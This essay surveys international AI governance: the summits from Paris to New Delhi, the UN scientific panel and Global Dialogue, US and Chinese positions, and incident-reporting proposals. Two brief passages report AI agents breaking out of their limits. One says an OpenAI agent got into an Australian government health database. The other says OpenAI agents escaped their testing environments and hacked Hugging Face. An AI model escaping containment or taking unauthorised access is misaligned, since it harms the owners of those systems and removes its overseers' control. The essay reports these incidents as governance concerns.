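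About 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, which was mainly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI. China and India signed, while the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later the United States was one of 89 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, but the declaration required so little that endorsing it did not signal a change of policy. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI" shortly before the declaration was due.

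### Did wider membership dilute the summits?

One view is that the summits lost focus as they grew. Endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while severe risks slipped down the agenda. The UN's consultations before its first Dialogue give this view some support. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If most of the world's governments care more about access to AI than about its extreme risks, a forum that includes them all will tend to reflect that.

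However, other things changed besides membership. France and India chose different themes for their summits, and the United States had a new president who regarded much talk of AI safety as a cover for regulation. A summit with 28 participants in 2025 would have faced the same American objections. When the UN Security Council, which has only 15 members, held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI in September 2026, the United States and China still took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

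Defenders of wider membership say the earlier arrangements were unfair. The ITU, a UN agency, argues that countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of the rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. There is also a practical case for wider membership. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia does not build frontier models, but its officials still need to know whom to call when something goes wrong with one, and how to describe what happened so that others can learn from it.

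Which argument is stronger depends on the forum's purpose. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That makes them what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states for any limit on how companies develop frontier models, and another 60 signatures cannot make up for the absence of either. Wide participation is more useful for reporting and preparing for incidents, because every country that takes part adds information.

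### The UN's scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out how the panel and dialogue would work. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Every year the panel produces a summary of existing research that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a problem but should not tell governments what to do about it.

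Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, so Bengio leads both the UN's review and the one that began at Bletchley. The panel's members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. They also warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence about it is clear. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

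A panel like this depends on governments' trust. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain asked them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. Ukraine abstained because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. In July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the first report did not establish the panel's independence.

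The panel has moved faster since then. In September it published a brief on AI agents, describing how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This gave diplomats an account of a serious incident within about two months, from a source that belonged to neither OpenAI nor any single government. It is too early to know whether any of them acted on it.

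### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take part, much as they do at the Internet Governance Forum, and two ambassadors co-chair it and write a summary. States do not negotiate the summary, so nobody can block it, but no government has agreed to it either.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, it was much broader than any G7 or OECD meeting.

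The UN Dialogue produced limited agreement. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September that identified four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. But they wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of the issues a governance forum would need to settle.

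Legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! looked for shared ground in the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Speakers often called for coordination but said little about where states could deal with dangers to peace or security. Universal access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that the scholars thought could lead to real commitments. If they are right, the Dialogue's first effects are more likely to appear in training programmes and shared computing centres than in how companies handle dangerous models.

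### What the United States and China want

The Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025, but American opposition soon grew. When the panel came up for appointment in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the project a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel.

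The United States still sent working-level officials to Geneva, where they spoke about adoption and economic growth. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, and that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing. The United States objects to global bodies that set rules, which leaves room for narrow cooperation with governments it chooses.

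China voted for the panel and urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips and AI that had 24 signatories by the end of June.

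Around the time of the Assembly's September session, Washington and Beijing reached what the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The G20's pledge on commercial espionage also began as a deal between the two governments. If the Dialogue later endorses rules on reporting AI incidents, researchers will have to check how much of their content was already in the bilateral deal.

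### Plans for the second session

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. They have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

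That review may also determine whether the Dialogue continues. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. This deadline could push governments to agree on something, or it could encourage the co-chairs to settle for wording that offends nobody, as happened in the UN's cyber talks when a forum's survival depended on consensus.

Several published proposals offer ways to avoid that outcome. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned before the first session against two days of scripted national statements, and suggested using the months between meetings to prepare more structured proposals. In the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij singles out child protection as a theme on which governments could move from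 discussion to cooperation. They may well do so, but any progress will be hard to credit to the UN because G7 leaders made commitments on the same subject in June 2026.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a plan that came out of the Geneva meeting under the name "Dialogue of Dialogues". The UN would connect existing initiatives without trying to regulate anyone, and smaller coalitions of countries would work out common standards that others could then adopt. Chatham House accepts that this cannot constrain the United States or China. As a first step it backs an idea from Costa Rica, a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with five parts:

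- shared terminology
- comparable classifications of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that different countries can exchange
- methods for testing models in many languages

This is the most promising proposal, partly because countries would gain access to one another's incident reports and give up almost nothing. If regulators copied an unusual category or list of required fields, researchers could also trace the copying and date it.

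A shared form makes it easier to learn from accidents but does not prevent them, and the most informative reports would have to come from developers in the United States and China. Some experts at the July discussion had modest hopes for the UN. One said its most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra.

### Military AI and the cyber norms

Because the Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies, states will have to discuss it elsewhere. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, examines what those talks could learn from the UN's work on cyber security and highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

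The cyber record suggests that some of these measures will transfer more easily than others. A directory of officials to contact in an emergency works for a malfunctioning drone much as it does for a computer intrusion, and states set up the cyber directory without resolving their legal disputes. Accountability is likely to be harder. Investigators can sometimes trace malware to the unit that wrote it, but they usually cannot tell from the site of an air strike whether a person or a program chose the target. A norm requiring human control over such decisions would therefore depend on records that only the attacking state holds.
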